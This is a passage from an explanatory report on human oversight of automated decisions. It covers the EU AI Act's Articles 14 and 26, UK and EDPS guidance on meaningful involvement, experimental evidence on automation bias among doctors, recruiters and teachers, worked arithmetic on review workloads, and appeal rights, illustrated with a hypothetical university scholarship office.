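The two governments had already agreed in September to set up a channel to communicate about AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Such a channel could help after an incident, but it would not show whether a person had been involved in a decision. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has publicly explained how it would monitor compliance. They also have not yet decided which operations count as major and how much a person has to do to count as involved.

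## Human oversight of individual decisions

A person reviewing an AI system's assessments of scholarship applications can correct individual results, but other people have already chosen the system's training data, what it is trained to predict and the screen layout. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, count the authority to influence a system's operation or effects as a typical part of human oversight.

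### Approving, monitoring and deciding whether to use a system

In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission named three ways a person can oversee a system: approving each case (human-in-the-loop), monitoring the system with the power to intervene (human-on-the-loop), and deciding whether to use it at all (human-in-command).

Approval and monitoring differ most when the reviewer does nothing. Suppose a reviewer responsible for 2,000 applications falls ill. The applicants have to wait if every decision needs the reviewer's approval, but if the reviewer only monitors, they receive decisions that nobody has checked.

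Monitoring and approval also catch different errors. Someone monitoring the totals can see that rural applicants win awards far less often than urban ones, which a reviewer reading one file at a time could easily miss. Someone who sees only the totals cannot pick out the applicant who nursed her dying father, because her refusal looks like 9,000 others.

The decision whether to use the system affects every applicant at once. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, addresses this decision in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). According to the checklist, a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly has a deficient design, and the organisation should not put it into use until it has fixed the problem. If a university's reviewers override a third of the recommendations,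 the university should therefore check the model for problems before it credits the reviewers with good oversight.

### What Article 14 requires of the provider

Article 14 of the AI Act covers how providers design high-risk systems. People must be able to oversee the system "effectively" while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply the system in a way that enables the people overseeing it, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

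- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a halt in a safe state, for instance with a "stop" button.

Bauer points out that this standard concerns what the reviewer is able to do, so having a person present is not enough to meet it. An inspector can easily confirm that a university appointed and trained a reviewer, but this is weak evidence that the reviewer could recognise a bad recommendation.

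The duty on automation bias is modest, because a reviewer can know that people trust machines too much and still have no time to check the machine. Sterz and colleagues find it odd that the article singles out this psychological problem, since exhaustion and low motivation also make people worse at oversight.

The stop button clearly makes sense for a factory robot. In a scholarship office, stopping means holding back the letters, and it is less clear what a "safe state" would be. If the delay runs past the enrolment deadline, the 1,000 people who should have won may also lose their places.

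Article 14 requires a second person only for remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Police, migration and border authorities may be exempt. The article does not guarantee a second check for other decisions, such as rejecting a scholarship applicant. The EDPS would have more than one person independently check any decision with legal effects or a high impact on someone's rights.

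### What Article 26 requires of the deployer

The deployer must find competent, trained people with enough authority to oversee the system. Under the European Commission's *Article 26* text, it must also give them the necessary support, monitor the system and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help decide about them. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

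The article does not mention time. "Support" could include enough hours to do the work, but the article also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A provider could settle this by writing a minimum review time into the instructions for use, which deployers must take measures to follow. However, few companies that sell a product to save time will want to set such a minimum.

Competence also depends on information that the deployer may not be able to get. Punzi and colleagues, who worked with a bank on AI-assisted recruitment, warn that a provider that builds on another company's general-purpose model may not get the technical details it needs. The deployer then struggles to oversee the system, even if its staff are well trained.

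### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues start from the view that the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if the person meets four conditions.

*Causal power* means that the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. For a tool that assesses university applications, it might be enough that the person can disregard a recommendation and report problems to the provider. A "pseudo-option", such as an override button whose effects another office routinely reverses, does not count.

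*Epistemic access* means that the person knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which action would help. They do not need perfect knowledge.

*Self-control* means being able to choose an action and carry it out. Someone who is drunk or badly short of sleep may lack it, and so may an alert person whose job is so dull that anyone's mind would wander.

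*Fitting intentions* means wanting to reduce the risks while giving proper weight to other interests. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides high rankings for people of colour. This person has power, knowledge and self-control but makes the results worse. Conflicting duties can also distort intentions, for example when a manager must prevent unfair hiring but also invite only the candidates who look best on paper.

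| Condition | Nearest duty in the AI Act | How it could fail in the scholarship office |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Ability to override and stop; authority | Another office restores the model's answer |
| Epistemic access | Ability to understand and interpret; competence and training | The reviewer sees a score but no application |
| Self-control | Awareness of automation bias; freedom to disregard the output | The reviewer has 400 similar files a day |
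| Fitting intentions | Little direct equivalent, though fines encourage compliance | The reviewer favours a friend's child |

The fourth row shows a gap in the Act, but an inspector could hardly measure intentions. An employer can influence them through the design of the job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies the four conditions to work design and suggests that people are more likely to have suitable intentions in a satisfying job, where they have autonomy and see their contribution as meaningful.

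According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions also make someone morally responsible, so effective oversight is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. This needs qualifying, because most people would blame a drunk reviewer's mistakes on the reviewer's decision to get drunk before work. On a literal reading, the reviewer lacks self-control and so is not responsible for those mistakes.

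*Don't blame me* (2026) studied people overseeing a system in a scenario that ended in a drone crash. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash than those who had one. This is evidence about how responsible people feel, which can differ from how responsible they are, but it suggests that a purely formal role may weaken the sense of responsibility it is supposed to create.

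The definition is also imprecise, because its conditions require "sufficient" power and knowledge without defining how much is sufficient. Sterz and colleagues leave this open on purpose, since a factory robot and an admissions tool need different kinds of oversight. The conditions are therefore more useful for diagnosing why an oversight arrangement fails than for certifying that one works.

### Meaningful involvement and the rubber stamp

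Data protection regulators address a narrower question, whether a decision counts as solely automated. A 2025 UK law defines such a decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) explains its test in *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a March 2026 report on recruitment. A person must be able to exercise real influence over the decision before it takes effect, and must have the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Someone who applies the system's result without seriously considering whether it is right is not meaningfully involved.

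The ICO found evidence that most of the employers it dealt with were in practice making solely automated decisions, though they thought they were using AI only to support decisions. In its case study, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The hiring manager is trained to review all the scores, but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, although the manager clicked the button and could have read the candidates' answers.

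The ICO says that people must be meaningfully involved in the decision about every candidate, including those with low scores. It also rejects the argument that designing the scoring counts as human involvement, because designers finish their work long before anyone applies and cannot change a particular result.

Employers can also comply with UK law by accepting that their decisions are solely automated and providing the safeguards it requires, including information about the decision and a way to contest it. According to Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), UK law is now more permissive than EU law about when organisations may make such decisions. The ICO's detailed guidance was still a draft when its consultation closed in May 2026. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reports that a statutory code, which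 courts will have to take into account, is unlikely to take effect before 2027.

The EDPS approaches the problem through working conditions. Its checklist, which it wrote for EU institutions as a self-assessment and not as a formal test of compliance, includes these measures:

- the task description states explicitly that the reviewer may override the system;
- each reviewer has a maximum workload per shift and no other tasks while reviewing;
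- reviewers can halt the whole system if they suspect a general fault, without risk of reprisal;
- the organisation records and analyses every override;
- auditors sample both positive and negative outcomes.

Sampling decisions about both accepted and rejected candidates would reveal the manager's failure in the ICO's case study, because all the candidates the manager neglected were rejected. Override records are harder to interpret. If reviewers change 1% of recommendations, the model may be excellent, or the reviewers may be approving its recommendations without checking them properly. The EDPS also suggests planting simulated errors where this harms nobody, which would help distinguish between these explanations.

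The checklist builds on the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The law firm Fox Rothschild summarizes that paper in *12 Myths About Automated Decision Making Systems Per the EDPS* (2025). The myths include the beliefs that a decision is not automated if a human supervises it, and that systems reliably hand over to people in unusual situations. Most systems detect their own limits too poorly to do this.

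In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million for unlawful automated decisions to suspend drivers and deactivate their accounts over low ratings or suspected fraud. Uber has appealed. National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* reports that no human assessment took place, so the case does not settle how much review would have been enough. The article, written by lawyers, suggests that nominal review or routine approval is unlikely to suffice.

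### Humanwashing and the case for nominal review

Companies and public bodies can also use a human reviewer mainly to reassure people. Wilson and colleagues call this "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates how environmentally friendly it is. They mainly criticize the phrase "human in the loop".

The phrase "in the loop" literally describes remote-controlled robots, where sensors send information to a person and the person's instructions travel back to the machine. A scholarship decision has no such loop, because information about the applicant goes in and a letter goes out. Wilson and colleagues add that being "in the loop" can mean having control or merely being kept informed, as when a colleague copies someone into an email. An organisation can therefore use the phrase truthfully to mean that a person is kept informed, while the public takes it to mean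 that a person has control.

They suggest asking what the person can see, when the person can intervene and whether intervening has any meaningful effect. These are good questions for a vendor. Their claim that a human role with no evident effect is probably humanwashing goes too far, because a careful reviewer of a very accurate model might change almost nothing for months. To find out whether the review is worthless, someone has to test whether the reviewer would notice a mistake.

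Nominal review has some benefits even when nobody studies the cases. It gives auditors a named official to question. It creates a pause before decisions take effect. Even an official who only clicks through the list would probably notice if a corrupted file had turned all 10,000 recommendations into refusals. It also keeps staff in the process, which would make it easier for the university to introduce more thorough checks later.

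However, the university could get these benefits without 10,000 separate clicks. One official could check the totals, look at a few dozen applications and release the whole batch in an afternoon. That would be cheaper and more honest, provided the university told applicants that a machine had decided most cases. The university would then have to meet the legal conditions for solely automated decisions, and it may prefer separate clicks mainly to avoid those conditions.

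### The time budget

Suppose the university decides that checking a recommendation against an application takes six minutes, compared with ten for reading the application from scratch. The work would take

6 × 10,000 = 60,000 minutes, or 1,000 hours.

The university assigns five members of staff for one 40-hour week. They have

5 × 40 × 60 ÷ 10,000 = 1.2 minutes per application.

The plan requires each reviewer to check 400 applications in an eight-hour day, which leaves 72 seconds for each one, even without breaks. The university itself thinks six minutes are necessary. A daily limit of the kind the EDPS recommends would make the shortage of time obvious, because a reviewer who spends six minutes on each application can check only 80 a day.

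Some checks may still be meaningful even if the average is 72 seconds. If 7,000 applicants clearly fail a formal requirement and the reviewer can confirm each failure in 20 seconds, those cases take about 39 hours. That leaves about 3.2 minutes for each of the other 3,000, which is still only a little over half of the six minutes.

If all the applications need real judgement, the reviewer with 72 seconds for each one has causal power, because she can change any recommendation, and she may have excellent intentions. But she only has time to compare the marks with the score and perhaps catch a typing error, not to read a letter about a dying father and consider what it means, so she lacks epistemic access. Later in the week, she may also lack the concentration that self-control requires. On the account of Sterz and colleagues, she is not responsible for missing the letter. Whoever allowed 200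 hours for 1,000 hours of work is much harder to excuse.

The same 200 hours would be enough to review 2,000 borderline or unusual applications properly, but the other 8,000 decisions would then be solely automated.

A reviewer who sees only an applicant number, a score and a recommendation can override the model, but she has no basis for choosing whom to help, so her overrides would be guesses even if she had more time. Sterz and colleagues note that Article 14(4) lists understanding the system's output but never mentions its input. A provider might therefore argue that it can leave the application off the reviewer's screen and still satisfy the list. That argument should fail, because the article's general requirement is that people can oversee the system effectively.

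The EDPS recommends masking sensitive data that a reviewer does not strictly need, and a university might reasonably hide names and ethnic origin. A father's illness is sensitive too, but masking it would hide from the reviewer the fact that could justify an exception.

Finally, suppose a reviewer has the whole file and six minutes, but must justify every override in writing and doesn't have to justify approvals. She has causal power and knowledge, but the rule affects her intentions because approving the model's output is easier and never requires an explanation. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who must file a report after an override may leave a bad output alone if they think they cannot explain the change well.

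The rule also takes up reviewers' time, which gives them a reason to agree with the system. If a reviewer with 2,000 applications and a 40-hour week overrides the system on 5% of them and spends ten minutes reporting each override, the reports take nearly 17 hours. That leaves 42 seconds for each application instead of 72.

The university has good reason to ask for explanations, since an unexplained override could be a favour to a friend. It could remove most of the imbalance by also requiring reasons for an equal number of approvals, selected at random after the reviewer has decided. She would then have to be ready to defend agreeing with the model as well as disagreeing with it.

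## Evidence on whether human reviewers catch AI errors

A reviewer can have the whole file, enough time and permission to disagree, and still not notice that the model is wrong. Psychologists studied this problem in aircraft cockpits long before universities used models to sort applications. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, quotes the standard definition of automation bias, which covers two kinds of error. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the system did not flag it, and a commission error when they follow a wrong recommendation. A scholarship reviewer makes an omission error by overlooking a forged transcript that the software did not flag, and a commission error by confirming the software's mistaken refusal of the applicant who nursed her dying father.

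In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed policies that rely on officials to check an algorithm's recommendations. According to Wilson and colleagues, Green found that these policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that there was no empirical evidence that this oversight improved decisions. He proposed requiring agencies to produce such evidence before they adopt an algorithm.

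Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled more than a hundred studies in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination did worse on tasks that involved making decisions, but better on tasks that involved creating something. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, but when the AI outperformed people, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own.

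This is a demanding comparison, because a doctor who uses AI may do better than a doctor who doesn't and still do worse than the AI alone. The loss is relative to what the AI would have achieved by itself, so an excellent model with a slightly harmful reviewer can still do better than a mediocre model with a helpful one. Wilson and colleagues' conclusion that better models may lead to poorer outcomes therefore doesn't follow. The systems in these studies are also older than today's language models, so the average is weak evidence of how large the loss would be now.

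### When review reduces errors

The effect of review on accuracy depends on three rates. Let e be the share of the model's recommendations that are wrong, d the share of those wrong recommendations that reviewers correct, and f the share of right recommendations that they wrongly override. After review, the share of wrong decisions is

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

so review reduces errors only if e·d is greater than (1 − e)·f. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on overloaded reviewers, counts only the errors that reviewers fail to detect. That leaves out the errors they introduce, which can be just as numerous.

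Suppose the scholarship model is wrong in 500 of 10,000 cases. Reviewers catch 40% of these mistakes and wrongly overturn 3% of the 9,500 correct recommendations. The number of wrong decisions is then

0.6 × 500 + 0.03 × 9,500 = 300 + 285 = 585.

The university has paid for a review that added 85 errors, because the reviewers changed 485 recommendations and improved only 200 of them. Review helps only if more than half of all overrides are right, which at this detection rate means f must stay below about 2.1%.

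The table gives the highest rate of wrongful overrides at which review still reduces errors.

| Model's error rate | Reviewers catch 20% | Reviewers catch 40% | Reviewers catch 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 1.1% | 2.1% | 4.2% |
| 20% | 5% | 10% | 20% |

When a model is very accurate, reviewers have few errors to correct and many correct recommendations that they could wrongly overturn, which fits the pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found. If a model errs in 1% of cases, reviewers who catch 80% of its errors but wrongly overturn 1% of its correct recommendations raise the overall error rate to about 1.2%.

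The total number of mistakes doesn't show who is affected. Suppose 1,000 applicants deserve an award, and the model's 500 mistakes are 250 undeserved awards and 250 undeserved refusals. Reviewers with the same rates as before would cut the undeserved refusals to about 172 and raise the undeserved awards to about 413. A university that worries most about wrongful refusals might accept that if it could fund every award, but it would have promised about 1,240 and can pay for only 1,000. If it withdrew 240 of them at random, about 333 deserving applicants would get nothing, compared with 250 without review.

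### Doctors who saw wrong suggestions

Many of the experiments come from medicine, where researchers often know the right answer. In *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023) asked each of 40 clinicians to look for a torn ligament in knee scans, both with and without AI help. The researchers attributed 45.5% of the errors made with AI help to automation bias, which affected clinicians at every level of expertise.

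This figure is a share of the mistakes that remained, not of all diagnoses, and the clinicians performed better with the AI than without it. In an invented example, if they had made 100 mistakes without the AI and 66 with it, the AI would have caused about 30 of the 66. Bauer cites the result as an example of the AI Act's provision on automation bias failing in practice. But a hospital could reasonably prefer 66 mistakes to 100, even if the AI caused some of the 66.

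A study of mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues had a much less reassuring result. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. The last column of the table applies the measured rates to those 40 mammograms.

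| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Errors overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 38% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 36% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 29% |

The 45.5% here is unrelated to the 45.5% in the knee study. Without human review, the simulated system would have been wrong 30% of the time. On these figures, the very experienced radiologists were barely more accurate than the system alone, and the others were less accurate. The inexperienced ones accepted most of the wrong suggestions and also departed from a fifth of the correct ones.

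The calculation can overstate the radiologists' mistakes. The researchers decided in advance which suggestions were right, so every disagreement with one of those counted as a mistake, although experts often disagree about mammograms. A hospital would also be unlikely to use a system that is wrong three times in ten.

People can also miss things because the AI did not flag them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a study led by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham, in which the AI sometimes failed to mark a cancer. The median reader's sensitivity, the share of cancers that a reader finds, dropped by 32 percentage points. Readers' fixation rates, measured by eye tracking, also fell. This suggests that they looked less carefully where the AI had marked nothing, so a reviewer may be unable to correct an omission because they never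 looked in the right place.

The same problem arises with language models, whose errors are more persuasive because the models write fluent arguments for their answers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the other group, after statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group. If the three flawed cases account for the whole difference, the doctors were about 29 percentage points less accurate on those cases.

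Automation bias may not account for all of that. The comparison group had correct advice on every case, so the doctors with flawed advice saw misleading advice and also lacked help that the others had. A third group with no AI would have separated these effects.

Doctors may not notice when an AI has led them to a wrong answer. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a crossover study by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked through difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. Their confidence rose with the AI even when they switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one. In about a third of cases, the increase in confidence was unjustified. A university that asked its reviewers to mark decisions they were unsure about could therefore miss many of the mistakes.

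### Recruiters and bankers with a biased adviser

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals recruited in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each professional made twelve choices, each between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if the person they chose had done well.

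About a third of the professionals worked without AI. Another third saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. The researchers told this group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the advice only weakly. Even when the model gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, though most of them would have earned more by always following the advice. They followed the discriminatory model as readily as the fair one. They favoured women without AI, showed no gender preference with the fair model, and favoured men with the generic model. The fair model did not remove their preference for German applicants.

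Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. A biased model that people mostly ignore can still change the overall pattern of decisions if its advice sways perhaps one choice in twenty, always in the same direction. A reviewer who looked back over twelve decisions would probably see nothing wrong.

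The experiment also suggests that people are not a neutral check on a biased machine. The professionals' own preferences affected their choices in every group, and both Germans and Italians tended to prefer people of their own nationality. In follow-up interviews with 13 of them, participants said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the system. The Commission's own summary, EU Policy Lab (2025), says that human oversight may even perpetuate discrimination. The results partly support this, but they also show that replacing a biased model with a fairer one made a difference that oversight did not.

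### Teachers who saw a suggested grade

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment especially relevant to UNESCO's concerns about AI in education. The researchers gave 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The work had five answers, and a list showed which were correct. The suggestion was too harsh if four answers were correct, since the fair mark was then 8, and too lenient if only one was correct, since the fair mark was then 2. Half the teachers read that a colleague had suggested the mark, and half read that an algorithm had. All the teachers then gave their own mark.

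When the suggestion was too harsh, the teachers' marks were on average 1.4 points from the fair mark if they thought the suggestion came from a colleague, and 1.6 points if they thought it came from an algorithm. After adjusting for differences between the groups, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label increased the gap by 0.3 points, or 22%. The label made no statistically significant difference for lenient suggestions.

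The 22% figure overstates how much the label mattered. A teacher who kept the 5 would have been 3 points out, so the average teacher removed only about half the error, regardless of who was said to have made it. Teachers did even worse with the lenient suggestion, where their marks were still 1.8 to 1.9 points from the fair one, perhaps because few like to give a mark as low as 2 out of 10. The teachers were experienced and had the corrected answers in front of them, but many did not arrive at a mark they could have worked out by counting.

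Even so, the difference between harsh and lenient suggestions matters to the students being graded. If teachers let an AI's harsh mistakes stand more often than a colleague's, some students will lose marks they would have kept had a colleague suggested the grade.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers take strictness as a sign of competence, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself. The teachers answered questions about the grader only after they had given their marks. They rated the human grader as more able than the algorithm in both situations, though by less when the mark was harsh. The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, but the differences between some of these groups are too uncertain for a school to choose its reviewers by age.

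No teachers in the experiment marked the work without a suggestion, so the results cannot separate the remaining error caused by the suggested 5 from that caused by the teachers' own habits. Two other experiments include that comparison. The registry entry for *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* describes schoolteachers who grade short pieces of work with no AI input, with a suggested grade, or with a suggested grade and a one-sentence reason. *Teacher Biases and AI* also puts different student names on otherwise identical scripts, which could show whether an AI assistant reduces favouritism or adds to it.

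Reviewers are sometimes right to follow the AI. In *Improving Medical Assessment Validity with Generative AI* (2026), teachers used a language model to sort medical exam questions by the kind of thinking they require. The model was 95% accurate, and the teachers who followed its suggestions became more accurate. An experiment that contains only wrong suggestions, like the Greek one, measures d but cannot measure f, so a teacher who rejected every suggestion would get a perfect score.

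### What makes reviewers less likely to follow a wrong output

*Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, an October 2026 survey of earlier reviews, found that those reviews mostly recommend remedies for cognitive bias or present them as design principles, without evaluating how well they work. Individual experiments have tested several of these remedies.

**Warnings** help somewhat. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked 175 students to diagnose an invented disease from the colours in tissue samples, a task that people can do well without help. The AI gave wrong advice on 10 of 60 samples. Students who had read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time misclassified 13% of those samples. Those who had read that it was right 80% of the time misclassified 20%, and those who had read nothing about its accuracy misclassified 29%. Only the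 difference between 13% and 29% was statistically significant, and only in the second half of the assisted trials.

Across all 60 samples, even the unwarned students were wrong in under 6% of cases, while the AI alone would have been wrong in nearly 17%. But the task was easy, and in a further experiment Vicente and Matute found that warned participants with AI help still made more errors than participants who had no AI.

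The unwarned students also kept making some of the AI's mistakes after the researchers switched it off. They misclassified 19% of the type of sample it had always got wrong, compared with 3% of equally difficult samples that it had got right. A committee that works with a biased model for several years might therefore retain some of the model's bias after the university withdraws it.

*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) describes a chest X-ray experiment in which clinicians followed incorrect advice even after a stronger warning that the system was unreliable. Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers behind the Greek experiment, said in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that people need to see specifically how and when their own judgement is likely to go wrong. Her team is developing a course for teachers based on that principle.

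Training reviewers in how AI works doesn't guarantee that they will catch its errors. All the doctors in the Pakistani trial had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a language model's output critically, and the planted errors still misled them. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so it doesn't show whether they would have done even worse.

There is better evidence for having reviewers **judge first**, before they see the AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and other designs that make people think before they rely on the AI. In an experiment with 199 people, these designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. Participants gave the most effective designs the lowest ratings, so a vendor that follows customers' preferences may remove the most useful feature.

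Judging cases before seeing the AI's recommendation also takes more time. If scholarship reviewers had to do this, every application would take the full ten minutes, and the model would save the university no time. Hospitals may have a separate reason to accept the extra time. A researcher interviewed by AJMC (2026) found that jurors were more likely to side with a patient over a missed diagnosis if the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's feedback. That finding concerns blame, though, and a second reading could protect a hospital in court without detecting more disease.

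Whether accountability reduces automation bias depends on what people are accountable for. Linda Skitka and colleagues reported in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000) that participants who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. The result does not suggest that holding a scholarship reviewer to a quota of 400 files a day would help. Accountability could help by making people check the AI's recommendations more thoroughly. *Check the box!*, a 2023 experiment on choosing job applicants, found that how intensively people verified those recommendations influenced the quality of their decisions.

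**Explanations** can justify wrong answers as well as right ones, and they have not reliably helped reviewers catch AI errors. Vicente and Matute cite studies in which explanations increased over-reliance, and the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between systems with and without them. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI predictions lowered the diagnostic accuracy of several hundred American clinicians to 61.7%. When the AI also showed what its predictions were based on, accuracy was 63.9%, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

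Signals about individual cases look more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors trained in using AI saw six recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors. Half the doctors also saw the model's average accuracy in tests and a traffic light for each recommendation, and they scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. The colour of each light was based on ratings by three other language models. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement came from doctors being more careful and how much from other AI systems pointing out the errors. If it came from the other AI systems, the doctors now depend on the traffic light, and nobody has yet tested what happens when it shows green for a wrong answer.

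A system can also withhold its output when that output is likely to mislead. Wang and colleagues identified a range of AI scores that tended to produce wrong diagnoses, and estimated that hiding the output in that range would reduce automation bias by 41.7%. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (2026) simulated a similar approach and found that withholding predictions helps when the human is more accurate than the model, but showing all of them works better when the model is more accurate. Both results are estimates rather than findings from trials with working clinicians.

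The university could use the same reasoning to choose which cases to review. Suppose that 300 of the model's 500 mistakes are among the 1,000 applications with the least certain recommendations, and that reviewers read only those applications. At the same detection and override rates as before, they would correct 120 mistakes and introduce 21, leaving 401 errors, compared with 585 when they reviewed everything. They could wrongly override up to 17% of the correct recommendations in that group without adding more errors than they removed. But nobody would review the other 200 mistakes, which might include the refusal of the applicant who nursed her father.

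### Whether the experiments apply to real reviews

Defenders of oversight can object that these tasks are artificial. No scholarship depended on the survey, and the Greek teachers' reward was a €0.50 donation to charity. Professionals at work know the person they are deciding about, can ask a colleague, and may have to defend their decision later. The teacher in Lowell, Massachusetts, who noticed the wrong essay scores caught the kind of error oversight is meant to catch, and laboratory experiments would not record such a case.

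The objection has some force, but working conditions can also make reviewers worse at catching errors. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* reports that automation bias is most pronounced in ambiguous or rare cases, under time pressure, and where the software makes acceptance the default. The Greek teachers had a list of correct answers and no deadline. Researchers also plant far more errors than a decent system makes in real work, and Naito cites research showing that people disproportionately miss rare errors.

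Naito also cites evidence from real reviewers, although it doesn't involve AI. When patent examiners are promoted, they get fewer hours for each application. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. A scholarship reviewer with 72 seconds for each application is under much the same time pressure.

Many decisions about people have no agreed right answer, which makes it hard to measure whether reviewers catch errors and also limits the comparisons between formulas and experts. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, makes this point about fairness in hiring. If people disagree about what the unbiased outcome would have been, nobody can easily prove that the AI unduly influenced the reviewer. The paper concludes that expert testimony is, for now, the only workable way to prove automation bias. In the scholarship office, someone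 must therefore decide what counts as a mistake before the rates e, d and f can be measured. The university could ask a panel to judge a sample of applications without seeing the recommendations, but the panel's judgement could also be disputed.

The other main reply is that oversight has purposes besides accuracy. In *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025) write that human oversight can promote dignity, legitimacy and accountability, and that people are more likely to trust an AI system if they know a person is involved. They add that oversight is not a cure-all, since people often oversee algorithms badly.

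An applicant might sensibly prefer a process that makes 585 errors but includes a person who can be questioned to one that makes 500 errors and has nobody to ask. Courts and juries make mistakes too, and few people want to replace them with whatever is most accurate. But in this example human review leads to 85 more wrong decisions, and a university that defends it on these grounds should tell applicants about the extra errors. The defence also works only if the reviewer really considers the case. If applicants trust the process because they believe someone will notice the model's mistakes, but reviewers miss 60% of them, the university's review does not deserve that trust.

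## Appeals, redress and public oversight

An applicant can still object after a reviewer has confirmed a wrong refusal, and someone outside the university can discover that the model treats a whole group badly. Both count as human oversight under UNESCO's Recommendation, because paragraph 35 says that human oversight includes "inclusive public oversight, as appropriate". Review by an individual is therefore only one form of oversight. The Recommendation does not define the phrase, but its list of people with a stake in AI governance includes equality bodies, the media and youth groups. The words "as appropriate" let each state decide how much public oversight to allow.

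### What a rejected applicant can ask for

Under paragraph 38 of UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, an organisation should tell people when an algorithm made or informed a decision, and people should be able to ask for more information. If the decision affects their rights and freedoms, they should also be able to get the reasons for it and make their case to a "designated staff member" who can review and correct it.

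The designated staff member matters most to the applicant who nursed her dying father, because she can explain this in a letter to that person, and the form had no place for it. But the paragraph sets no deadline for an answer and does not require the university to hold a place open in the meantime, so a correction could come after enrolment has closed, too late to help her much. It also does not require the staff member to be someone other than the reviewer who confirmed the refusal.

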